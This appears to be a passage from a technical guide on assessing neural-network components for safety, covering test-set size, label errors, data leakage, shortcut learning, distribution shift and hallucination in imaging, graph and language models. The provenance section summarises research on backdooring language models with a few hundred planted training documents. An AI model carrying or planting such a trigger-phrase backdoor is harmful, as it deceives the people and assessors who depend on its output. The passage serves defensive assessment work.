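The developer can now count the examples of each condition in the data. Suppose heavy snow appears in 1 of every 1,000 pictures, and each picture shows a different obstacle. A set of 100,000 pictures then has 100 snowy ones. If the developer sets aside 20% for testing, 20 snowy pictures go into the test set and 80 remain for training. Even if the network misses none of the 20, the zero-failure bound on its miss rate in snow is still 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

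| Share of pictures with the condition | In 100,000 pictures | In the 20% test set | Upper limit on miss rate if none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 4 | 53% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 95% |

Combinations of conditions quickly become rare. If 1 obstacle in 50 appears in fog and 1 in 100 is a crouching person, and the two are unrelated, only 1 in 5,000 is a person crouching in fog. A test set of 20,000 obstacle pictures would contain about 4 of them.

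Whether an upper limit of 14% on the miss rate in snow is acceptable depends on how often real obstacles appear in snow. If that is as rare as in the pictures, snow adds at most 0.001 × 0.14 = 0.00014 to the overall miss rate, which must not exceed 0.001. One such gap would be tolerable, but seven would use up almost all of the permitted miss rate. That total is pessimistic, because the true rates are unlikely to be at their upper limits in all seven conditions at once, but an open railway line has far more than seven rare conditions.

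Collecting more pictures at random is slow. Lowering the limit for snow to 1% takes about 300 snowy test pictures, which means collecting about 1.5 million pictures at random. Sending a camera team out when it snows is much cheaper. NCC Group accept such deliberate over-representation where a failure would be dangerous, for instance by giving a leak detector more examples of leaks than a plant would normally produce.

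The overall score then no longer describes normal service. In ISO/IEC 5259's terms, a balanced dataset is often not representative. If half of the test obstacles are in fog, a detector that misses 5% in fog and 0.1% elsewhere misses 2.55% overall. On a line where 2% of obstacles appear in fog, the same detector would miss about 0.2%. The developer should therefore report each condition separately and weight the results by how common the conditions are in service.

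Developers also fill gaps by altering pictures they already have. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes flipping, cropping, and changing the light or contrast, among other methods. This can make a network more robust, but 200 pictures made from 20 snowy scenes still show only 20 scenes. An assessor should ask for a table showing how many independent scenes the training set and the test set each contain for each condition. For the assistant, the table should list types of equipment, partly because language models make more false statements about things their training text rarely mentions.

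### Audit the labels

These counts mean little if the labels are wrong. The best-known audit of labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. It used confident learning, in which a program compares each label with a trained model's predictions and flags the labels that look wrong. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or each example in a random sample of those flagged in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

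On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet, a standard test for image networks, nearly 6% of the labels (2,916 of 50,000) were wrong. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in two image sets and found that the ranking of the models did not change. But the labelling errors were mostly systematic, and large networks reproduced them more closely than small ones. If the share of mislabelled examples in ImageNet had been only 6% higher, the small network ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

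For a safety claim, the error rate matters more than the ranking. The invented detector must miss fewer than 0.1% of obstacles, and even MNIST has a higher rate of label errors than that. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 scenes with a person on the track, but the annotators overlooked 5 people in thick fog. A network trained on labels from the same annotators might well overlook the same 5. It would then score 995 out of 995, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its miss rate, although it misses 0.5%. Adding more scenes labelled by the same annotators would make the wrong figure look more certain without correcting it.

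Schnitzer and colleagues set checkable requirements for label quality. The developer needs written guidelines, annotators who have passed a test on them, human review of a set share of the labels, and an automatic search for suspicious labels. Without guidelines, one annotator may take "rail" to mean the metal and another the whole track. The researchers also propose training the same network on accurate labels and on deliberately degraded ones, to see how much the errors matter.

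Letting a developer exclude suspicious pictures instead of having someone relabel them is risky. In the ImageNet audit, 46% of the flagged labels were not errors, and some of the pictures were difficult rather than mislabelled. A railway that excluded every flagged picture could remove pictures taken in fog from its training data.

The assessor should ask for the labelling guidelines, the annotators' disagreement rate, and an audit by people who did not label the data. The audit needs a random sample that includes unflagged labels and scenes marked as clear, because overlooking a person is the dangerous kind of error. If 3,000 randomly chosen labels contain no error, the error rate is probably below 0.1%.

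The assistant can learn from bad labels too. If an engineer added a detail from memory to an example summary, training on that summary rewards the network for writing something the record doesn't contain.

### Separate training from test data

Leakage means that information from the test set has entered training, so a network can score well by remembering it. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found a severe case in drug research. They studied networks, many of them graph networks, that predict how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Developers usually train these networks on a database called PDBbind and test them on a benchmark called CASF. Graber and colleagues compared the three-dimensional structures in both and found that 49% of the test cases had a close match in the training data.

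To find out how much this helped, they wrote a program that does no learning and just averages the answers of the five most similar training cases. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values (1 is perfect), which was competitive with some published networks. They then removed the 4% of training cases that resembled test cases and another 7.8% that largely repeated each other, and retrained the networks. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square error) on the 2016 version of CASF.

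| Method | Original training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up five similar cases | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy, a CNN | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, a graph network | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without any data on the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

The scale is logarithmic, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten in binding strength. Pafnucy's typical error rose from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30, which is not much better than the lookup program's error. The last row shows that, with the original data, a network could predict fairly well how strongly a molecule binds to a protein without any information about the protein.

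GEMS held up best, but it is Graber and colleagues' own model. It did much worse on the filtered data at first and recovered after they redesigned it. If they consulted the test scores during the redesign, some of the recovery may come from fitting the design to the test. The 144 test cases that never had a match in the training data are a better argument for filtering. On these, GEMS's typical error was 1.367 after training on the smaller, filtered set and 1.483 after training on the original one.

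Other work on the same database supports this. *HonestAffinity* (2026) cites findings that several published methods lost 0.10 to 0.20 in correlation on another leak-proof version of the data. *GRIPHIN*, another model for the same task, was evaluated on both leak-proof versions because scores on the usual test set may overstate performance.

For the invented detector, the near copies are successive pictures of one obstacle. A random split would put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The developer should keep all the pictures from one approach in the same set, and preferably all those from one section of line.

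Reusing a test set also leaks information. Suppose a developer retrains the detector 20 times, every version misses 1% of obstacles, and each is tested on the same 300 obstacles. A single version has a 5% chance of detecting all 300. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. The developer could then present that version as an improvement.

An assessor should ask for the splitting rule, a search for the closest training match to each test case, and the score of a simple lookup program. They should also ask how often anyone has used the test set. Graber and colleagues could retrain only two of the published models they wanted to check, mostly because code, instructions or data were missing. It is sensible to require all of these in the supplier's contract.

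### Split sequences by time

Recurrent networks and transformers often forecast from a series of readings. Splitting those readings at random into training and test sets almost inevitably gives misleading test results, because the network trains on readings from both before and after the ones in the test, while in service it has only past readings.

In a hypothetical example, a pump bearing warms steadily by 0.1 °C a day for 100 days. A crude model predicts each day's temperature by copying that of the nearest day in its training data. If the developer picks 20 test days at random, nearly all of them have a training day next to them, and the typical error is about 0.1 °C. If the developer trains on days 1 to 80 and tests on days 81 to 100, the nearest training day is always day 80. The errors then grow from 0.1 °C to 2 °C and average 1.05 °C, about ten times as much. The second test correctly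 shows that the model can't forecast at all.

The developer should leave a gap between the training period and the later test period. If each input covers 24 hours and a new one starts every hour, neighbouring inputs share 23 readings, so the developer should drop at least a day of data at the boundary. The developer must also use only the training period to calculate the averages for scaling the data. Labels can also contain information from later events. If a pump breaks in May and an engineer then labels its March record "early bearing damage", the network learns from information that was not available in March.

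Splitting by time does not remove every leak. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) reports that a date cutoff made overlap in the protein data less likely, but that highly similar cases could still appear on both sides. Similarly, data from the same pump, with its own quirks, would appear in both the training and test sets. If the network will monitor pumps it has never seen, the developer should also keep all data from some pumps out of training and use it for testing. A single test period may be unusual, so it is better to test on more than one, for example by training up to March and testing on April, then training up to April and testing on May.

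### Look for shortcuts

Even when the test data are properly separated from the training data, a network can pass for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but not reliably elsewhere. Two older studies of chest X-rays are still among the clearest demonstrations.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The team trained a CNN on X-rays from both systems and measured its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The CNN's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same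 two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third system, in Indiana.

Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a CNN could tell Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays apart from the rest more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the hospital doesn't help within a single hospital system, where the same pneumonia network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. With a tenfold difference, the network's internal score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

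The result for Indiana is less certain than it looks, because the X-rays from there included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Networks trained at a single site did about as well in Indiana as at that site. The scores within each hospital system are stronger evidence, and any developer with data from several sources can calculate such scores for each source.

COVID-19 datasets were a more extreme case. Several research groups had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all other X-rays from another, so a model could infer the diagnosis from the source of the image. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained CNNs on such data and found that performance fell by half on X-rays from other sources. When they swapped the small left/right markers between X-rays, the predictions shifted with the markers, and by more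 than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

They also found that an outside test can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise the sex and position of patients at other hospitals too. If either is correlated with the disease both in the training data and at the outside hospital, the network will do well on the outside test without detecting the disease.

A follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describes a test for the data themselves. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one technical property of a picture, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the infected patients from the others, the data contain that shortcut. The test detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging,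 but it rules out only the shortcuts someone thought to test for.

In the railway example, a team might stage every obstacle on one test track and photograph empty track everywhere else. The network could then learn to recognise the test track instead of the obstacles, even if every label is correct. An assessor should ask for a table of sources and labels, and be wary of any source that contains only obstacles or only empty track. The assessor can also test the network by editing the obstacle out of a picture. If the network still reports an obstacle, it was using the background.

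The assistant could learn a shortcut from one contractor's reports. If nearly all of them end with "test satisfactory", it may supply the phrase when the contractor has left it out of a report.

### Establish where the data came from

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to them since. NCC Group compare three common sources. Data from the actual plant fit the application best but contain few faults. Open and commercial collections are larger but usually have a different mix of cases. Simulated data can fill gaps, but every simulator simplifies what it models. Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing both a network's scores and its internal activity on real and simulated images, because a network can score similarly on both while processing them differently.

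Language models are harder to trace, because developers usually start from a model that another company has trained on a huge amount of text. NCC Group point out that these models often lack provenance and may contain backdoors, which make a model misbehave only under particular circumstances. Someone can create a backdoor by planting documents in the training data, which is a form of data poisoning.

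In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. These results contradict what researchers had mostly assumed until recently, that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

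An assessor therefore can't assume that the rest of the training data will dilute a small amount of untrusted text. Spot checks are unlikely to find it. If 250 documents among 100 million are bad, a random sample of 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of containing even one. Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss the problem, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

The study's largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and its main experiments used gibberish output because it is easy to measure. Related experiments, which tried to make models switch language or comply with harmful requests, showed the same dependence on the number of documents. None of the experiments tested anything as subtle as a false valve report. Souly and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the data, so their results provide little evidence about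 how likely an attack is. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect, but at a rate they could not predict.

Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a bought model on a plant's own records is a form of retraining, so the supplier's validation no longer applies. But the plant can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

The assessor should ask for a register that lists the source, date and licence of each batch of data, every change to it, and who could make changes. NCC Group want configuration control for the data, the training process and the final model, since even the order of the training examples can affect the result. ISO/IEC 5259 covers this under traceability and governance. If a supplier won't disclose its training data, the assessor should record the gap and look for safeguards outside the model.

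### Watch for distribution shift in use

Even good data get out of date. Houben and colleagues trace distribution shift to causes such as new weather, a different camera set-up, or a change in how often each kind of object appears. These all change the input, but the meaning of an input can change too. For example, a plant might redesign its forms so that "S" stands for "suspended" instead of "satisfactory". The assistant would then summarise familiar-looking records wrongly.

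A network's own confidence is a poor indicator of whether an input is unlike anything in its training data. Houben and colleagues report that image networks often give highly confident answers to such inputs. Ullrich and colleagues recommend continuously comparing operational data with the training data, which makes it possible to notice when an assumption no longer holds.

The alarm threshold has to come from the safety requirement. One common measure of shift, the population stability index, adds up the following for every category:

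(share in use − share in training) × ln(share in use / share in training)

If the share of obstacles in fog rises from 2% to 6%, the index is 0.04 × 1.10 + (−0.04) × (−0.04), or about 0.05. Banks, which use the index to monitor credit scores, commonly treat anything below 0.1 as stable. But if a detector misses 5% of obstacles in fog and none in clear air, this shift would triple its overall miss rate, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

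People have to check a regular sample of outputs against the truth to detect the new meaning of "S", because comparing inputs would not reveal it. The assessor should ask which quantities the operator monitors, how the alarm thresholds follow from the permitted failure rate, how many outputs people check each month, and who can take the component out of service. The operator should also report planned changes, such as a new camera or form, before they happen.

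If a shift is permanent, the operator can narrow the operating domain or have the network retrained. Retraining brings in new data, which need the same checks.

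## Testing image, recurrent and graph models for fabricated content

Image, recurrent and graph networks can hallucinate, as chatbots do, by filling gaps in their input with fabricated content that looks right. This can happen even when the training data are clean. Ordinary test scores often hide these errors because they average over many pixels, words or atoms.

### What a scanner leaves open

The cause is easiest to see in image reconstruction. A medical scanner records measurements, and a program then works out which image would have produced them. In the simplest form

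y = Ax

where x is the list of true pixel values, A is a table of numbers that describes the scanner, and y is the measurement. An MRI scanner collects its data line by line, so a hospital can shorten the scan by collecting fewer lines. A then loses information, and many images fit the same measurement.

Suppose a scanner images two pixels but measures only their sum. The patient's tissue is uniform, with x = (5, 5), so y is 10. But (9, 1) and (2, 8) also give 10. A change such as (4, −4) has no effect on the measurement, and all such changes form the null space of the measurement matrix A. A trained network fills in this part of the image from its training data. If most training images with a sum of 10 had a bright left pixel, the network may return (9, 1). That image fits the measurement exactly but contains a bright spot that isn't in the tissue.

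*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* and *Artifacts in photoacoustic imaging* both trace hallucinations to what the network has learned about typical images. The second paper is a review of photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and sound.

### Hallucination maps

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, proposed a way to locate such inventions. They split an image into a measurement component, which the scanner data determine reliably, and a null component, which is everything else. For the two-pixel scanner, the measurement component shares the sum equally between the pixels:

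(9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, −4)

They then calculate two hallucination maps:

measurement-space map = measurement component of the output − image from the scanner data alone

null-space map = null component of the output − null component of the true object

The "image from the scanner data alone" comes from a standard formula, the truncated pseudoinverse, which uses no knowledge of typical objects. Here it gives (5, 5), so the first map is zero. The true tissue has a null component of (0, 0), so the second map is (4, −4), the invented spot. If the network had returned (9, 3), its measurement component would have been (6, 6) and the first map (1, 1), because the output would not match the scan data.

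An assessor can calculate the first map for any patient. The second requires the true object, so it can be calculated only in tests where a complete scan is available. The second map is usually more important, though, because developers can build the network so that its output always agrees with the measurement.

The definition also misses some errors. The null-space map is zero wherever the output's null component is zero, so if the true tissue were (9, 1) and a program returned (5, 5), a real spot would disappear and the map would be blank. Bhadra and colleagues also exclude false structures that come from noise rather than from assumptions about typical objects. In one of their examples, noise produced the same false structure with every method they tried. A radiologist would see that structure whatever its cause, so an assessor should also check the ordinary difference between output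 and truth.

In one experiment, researchers trained a U-Net, a type of CNN, on 2,500 brain images from adults, using simulated scans with a third of the usual data. On other adults' images, the U-Net hallucinated less than two methods that don't learn from training images. On children's images from different scanners, it did about as badly as those two methods, so its training helped only when the patients resembled those in the training data.

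### Unstable reconstructions

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested four networks for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT) in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. For some of these networks, they used a program to search for a tiny input change that would alter the output as much as possible. One change to a heart scan was invisible to the eye but produced false detail that a doctor could hardly have dismissed as physically implausible.

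They also inserted playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT" into images, simulated the scans and checked whether the details survived. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. The heart network, called Deep MRI, kept them even though its training images contained no symbols or letters. Deep MRI was highly stable in this test despite being highly unstable in the other, so an assessor can't substitute one test for the other.

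A third test gave five of the networks more scanner data than they had been trained for. Only Deep MRI improved, while one network stayed about the same and three got worse. This matters if hospital staff can change the scan settings.

Antun and colleagues found that conventional methods withstood the same changes. That comparison is biased towards the conventional methods, because the search program had looked for changes that would disrupt the networks. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, reports that Darestani and colleagues found that conventional methods were also sensitive and that networks were more robust. A network's instability is therefore a poor reason to prefer an older method that has not been tested in the same way.

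### What radiologists found in the fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge showed that hallucination also occurs without a deliberate attack. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports 19 submissions from eight groups, using data from 7,299 brain scans. The organisers withheld the complete versions of 894 scans and gave the groups only a quarter or an eighth of the data from each.

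The organisers ranked the submissions by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images and averages the results. Six radiologists then judged how well the three best submissions in each track showed disease. According to *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), many of the top models hallucinated, and SSIM did not reveal it. Some hallucinations made abnormal structures look normal.

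This can happen because the score is an average over patches. A false spot of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 320 by 320 pixel image. Even if every patch that touched the spot scored zero, the average would fall by well under 1%.

If a model shows healthy-looking tissue in place of a tumour, that is a hallucination as well as a missed diagnosis. Test teams that look only for extra objects will overlook it.

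In the 2019 challenge, many submissions did well with a quarter of the data, but all of them began to miss disease when they had only an eighth. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, also finds that the risk of hallucination grows as the scanner collects less data, and that excessive smoothing can imitate one sign of prostate cancer and erase others. The definition of the operating domain should therefore limit how far staff may shorten the scan.

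Newer products still have this problem. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial deep learning method for MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans of the same patients showed no lesion in those places. Iagaru and colleagues take the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. The study supports that claim less strongly than they suggest, because "artefact" covers many kinds of flaw and most of them may not look like anatomy.

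### Why better training cannot remove every invention

In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling and colleagues explain why even very accurate networks hallucinate. Suppose a network for the two-pixel scanner correctly returns (9, 1) for patients with a bright spot. A patient with uniform tissue also produces a measurement of 10, so the network must return (9, 1) for that patient too, showing a bright spot that isn't there.

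Now suppose the scanner is slightly better, so that the spot gives 10.1 and uniform tissue gives 10.0. A network could learn the difference and be right about both patients, but noise of 0.1 would then make the spot appear or disappear. This trade-off between accuracy and stability comes from the scanner rather than from a badly designed network.

Iagaru and colleagues worked out which details a network can invent. They call an output consistent if running it through the scanner model reproduces the measurement to within the noise level ε. The true image also meets this condition, so the scanner model's results for the two images can differ by at most 2ε, and any invented detail has to fit within that margin.

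If the noise in the two-pixel scanner is below 0.5, a consistent network can add the false change (4, −4), which leaves the sum unchanged, but not (4, 0), which would put the sum off by 4. Checking consistency is therefore useful because it rules out some false details.

No method can keep its worst error below half the width of the feasible set, the set of realistic images that fit the measurement. For example, if two pixels can each range from 0 to 10 and their sum is 10, the left pixel could have any value in that range. A guess of 5 is wrong by at most 5, and any other guess could be wrong by more. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a consistent method which commits to one answer will invent details of any size below half that width for some patients. Adding noise during training, a common way to make networks robust, doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, the hospital has to collect more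 data or otherwise narrow the range of possible images.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to sharpen blurred handwritten digits, leaving all examples of 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, the network produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images and accurately reconstructed even the digits it had not been trained on. With noise, networks of the same design turned some digits into others, such as a 4 into a 9, and did so more often as the noise increased. Every false digit was consistent with its blurred input.

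Nobody has the full set of realistic images, so researchers estimate the width from a collection, and the estimate is often too small and never too large. A collection without a rare kind of tumour therefore makes the scanner look safer than it is. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain MRI images and found no two with measurements close enough to be confused, so the automatic version of their method was inconclusive.

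### Recurrent models: translations and captions

Much of the early work on hallucination in text concerned recurrent networks. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Lee and colleagues added a single word to sentences before a network translated them. Some of the translations were fluent but unrelated to the original sentences. Training the network on altered sentences made this much less frequent.

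*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), by Rohrbach and colleagues, examined programs that describe photographs. Many used a CNN to process the picture and an LSTM to write the caption. The researchers counted hallucinations with a measure called CHAIR:

CHAIR = objects named but absent from the picture / all objects named

If a caption mentions a table, a chair and a cup, and the picture has no cup, the CHAIR score is 1/3. Models with the best scores for caption quality didn't always hallucinate less. Those scores were based on similarity to captions written by people, so one false object among many suitable words lowered them only slightly. Models that hallucinated more tended to name objects that fitted the sentence, whether or not they were in the picture. CHAIR catches only objects on a fixed list, so it misses an invented colour or action.

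Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most translation systems, and models that combine images and text have largely replaced the old captioning programs. The newer systems are far better but still fabricate content, so these two studies are now more useful for their methods than for their error rates.

Recurrent networks are still used to monitor equipment, where a fabrication looks like a normal reading. In a hypothetical plant, an LSTM forecasts a pump's temperature from its sensor readings. The sensor fails and keeps reporting 60 °C, but the network still forecasts the usual afternoon rise, so the pump looks healthy to an operator. The forecast may even be right, but the input no longer supports it.

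### Graph networks: atoms that fly apart and disputed materials

Chemists use graph networks to calculate the forces between atoms, with each atom as a node. A simulation moves the atoms slightly according to these forces, recalculates and repeats. A simulated nanosecond typically takes about a million such steps.

In *Forces are not Enough* (2022), Fu and colleagues compared several such networks and found that a low error on test forces did not guarantee a realistic simulation. A small error can push the atoms into an arrangement that is rare in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the molecule may eventually fly apart.

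Some networks predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, which is faster but can violate conservation of energy. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences for simulations. A simple check is to move an atom around a closed loop and add up the work the forces do, which should be zero. If the four sides of a square contribute 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2 units, the atom gains 0.1 units of energy on every lap, and the simulated material heats up.

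The total can also be exactly zero when the forces are wrong. Deng and colleagues reported in *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) that several widely used models underestimate energies and forces for atomic arrangements other than the most stable ones, because their training data contain too few of these arrangements. Such a model could conserve energy perfectly and still predict that atoms move through a material too easily.

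The term "hallucination" fits most of these errors poorly. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, also includes a plausible appearance in the definition. A wrong force is an ordinary numerical error, and a molecule that flies apart is obviously wrong. The term fits better when a simulation runs smoothly but shows a structure or reaction that does not exist.

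In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its graph networks, called GNoME, had helped to find 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it considered the most stable. The networks proposed candidates, and a quantum-mechanical calculation then tested them. In the final round, the calculation confirmed more than 80% of the proposals for which the networks had the full structure, and identified the rest as network errors.

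Most of the criticism concerned structures that had passed this test. Cheetham and Seshadri reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence of materials that were new, credible and useful. Many of the structures resembled known compounds or contained rare radioactive elements. This is a fair objection to calling them discoveries, but a stable crystal isn't a hallucination just because it has no practical use.

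The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported in the same month that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none were new, for two main reasons. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in many real materials similar elements share positions at random, and these mixed versions were often already known. The automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was also poor and misidentified some products.

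An assessor should trace each false claim to the step that produced it. At the A-Lab, retraining the graph network that helped choose the targets would have left the X-ray analysis as unreliable as before. The term "hallucination" is easiest to defend for the X-ray analysis, because a report that names a compound the sample doesn't contain looks valid but the measurement doesn't support it.

### A test procedure

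The tester can **compare the output with the measurement** by running the output image through the scanner model and checking that the result matches the real measurement to within the noise. This catches a false (9, 3) but misses a false (9, 1) and any other error in the null space. It also depends on the scanner model being right. The tester therefore needs some complete scans to calculate the null-space map.

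The invented obstacle detector has no such scanner model, but its developer can record journeys on track that staff have confirmed to be empty. Suppose the railway accepts one false emergency stop per 1,000 hours. By the rule of three used earlier for missed obstacles, the detector has to run for 3,000 hours without a false report, which is 108 million pictures at ten per second. The hours should come from many journeys, because a detector that is wrong only about one bridge will pass if the recordings leave out that bridge.

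A tester can insert known small features into an image to find real details that the network removes. The tester adds a small lesion to a complete image, simulates the shortened scan and checks whether the lesion survives. This test provides little evidence about false details that appear in healthy patients, and none about kinds of lesion that the tester didn't insert.

Iagaru and colleagues reverse this test to find out whether a detail in a finished image could be false. For a scanner with a known linear model, the steps are:

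1. Check that the reconstruction is realistic and consistent with the measurement.
2. Take a detail of interest from another image, such as a cyst or a patch of healthy tissue, and move it to the place in question.
3. Remove the part of the change that the scanner would record, and blend the rest into the image.
4. Judge whether the new image still looks realistic.

If two images give the same measurement but show medically different things, the measurement can't distinguish between them. In the two-pixel scanner, the third step subtracts (2, 2) from a detail of (4, 0), leaving (2, −2).

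In brain scans made from an eighth of the data, a small cyst survived this process and still looked real. The U-Net's output hardly changed when the cyst was present, so the network would have hidden a real one. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurement, so no network consistent with the measurement could have invented it. In satellite images, the measurement showed whether a group of houses was there, but not whether a building was in good repair. The test covers only the details the tester chooses, and experts may disagree about whether the result looks realistic.

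The tester repeats the test with altered inputs, adding realistic noise, searching for the small change that most damages the output, and varying the amount of data. Some generative models also produce several images from one measurement, and disagreement between them is a warning of fabricated content. Agreement is only weak evidence that the content is real, because a network that always puts a bright spot on the left, whether or not one exists, is perfectly stable. Iagaru and colleagues show that a method can even hallucinate because it is too stable.

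Mondal and Jagtap argue that models for science have to obey conservation laws strictly as well as predict accurately. Testers can similarly check the invented detector's output against physical constraints. At 120 km/h a train covers about 33 metres per second, so an obstacle 300 metres ahead should look about 12% larger one second later. A smear on the lens stays the same size, so the check catches it if the detector reports it as an obstacle. The check misses a shadow between the rails that is reported as an obstacle, because the shadow grows exactly as a real object would.

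**Experts should mark both invented structure and missing disease.** They need the complete scan or other independent evidence beside the output, because hallucinations can look convincing. They should not know which method produced each image. The radiologists in the fastMRI challenge had the complete scans and did not know which team had made each image, but they saw only six cases per track. If none of six independent cases contains a hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 39%. Experts also miss subtle details and can't identify errors in the reference itself.

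The same tests can be adapted to networks that don't produce images:

| Test | Recurrent network that forecasts pump temperature | Graph network that predicts atomic forces |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with measurement | Compare each forecast with the later reading from a second sensor | Recalculate forces by quantum mechanics at points along the simulation |
| Insert known features | Add the early signs of a recorded fault to healthy readings | Include a crystal defect whose energy is already known |
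| Alter the input | Freeze or disconnect the sensor | Rotate the molecule, which should rotate the forces equally |
| Check physical constraints | Reject a rise that the motor's heat could not cause | Check that energy stays constant and bonds remain intact |
| Ask experts | Have engineers look for normal forecasts before real breakdowns | Have chemists check the structure and how anyone identified it |

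A realistic, stable and physically possible detail in the null space can pass every test that lacks an independent reference. The developer should therefore tell users which details the measurement cannot confirm or rule out. For the brain scanner, the instructions might say that an eighth of the data is not enough to rule out a small cyst, and that a doctor who suspects one needs a longer scan.

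## Measuring fabricated statements in language models

A language model fills gaps much as the MRI networks do. When its training text and prompt leave several continuations open, it still produces one, usually worded as confidently as a well-known fact. Language models are harder to test than MRI networks because the tester can't check a sentence by running it back through a model of the measurement. The tester has to know which statements are true, or which ones the supplied document supports, and these are separate questions.

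### Why predicting text produces false statements

*A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that a language model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Suppose the training text contains thousands of sentences like "valve V-212 passed its test on 14 March", but nothing about valve V-377. If a user asks when V-377 passed its test, the model has learned that a date comes next, but not which one. It spreads its probability over many dates, and the program picks one. That date is almost certainly wrong, and the valve may never have been tested.

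In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Missing facts are only one cause of fabricated statements. In ten trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" instead of one, because it processes tokens rather than separate letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out step by step and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. Fine-tuning adds a tendency to agree with the user, so "confirm that V-377 passed" is a riskier prompt than "what does the record say about V-377?"

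### Generating text is at least as hard as judging it

Kalai and colleagues prove that errors arise even when every training sentence is true, so false training data can't be the whole explanation. Their proof compares writing valid text with a simpler task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to tell valid texts from random errors in an equal mix of the two.

Any language model can act as this classifier. It calls a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then says

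error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses / wrong responses) − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. If the model gives a true statement too little probability, the missing probability has to go to other statements, and most of the available ones are false. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts make up only half of the classifier's test.

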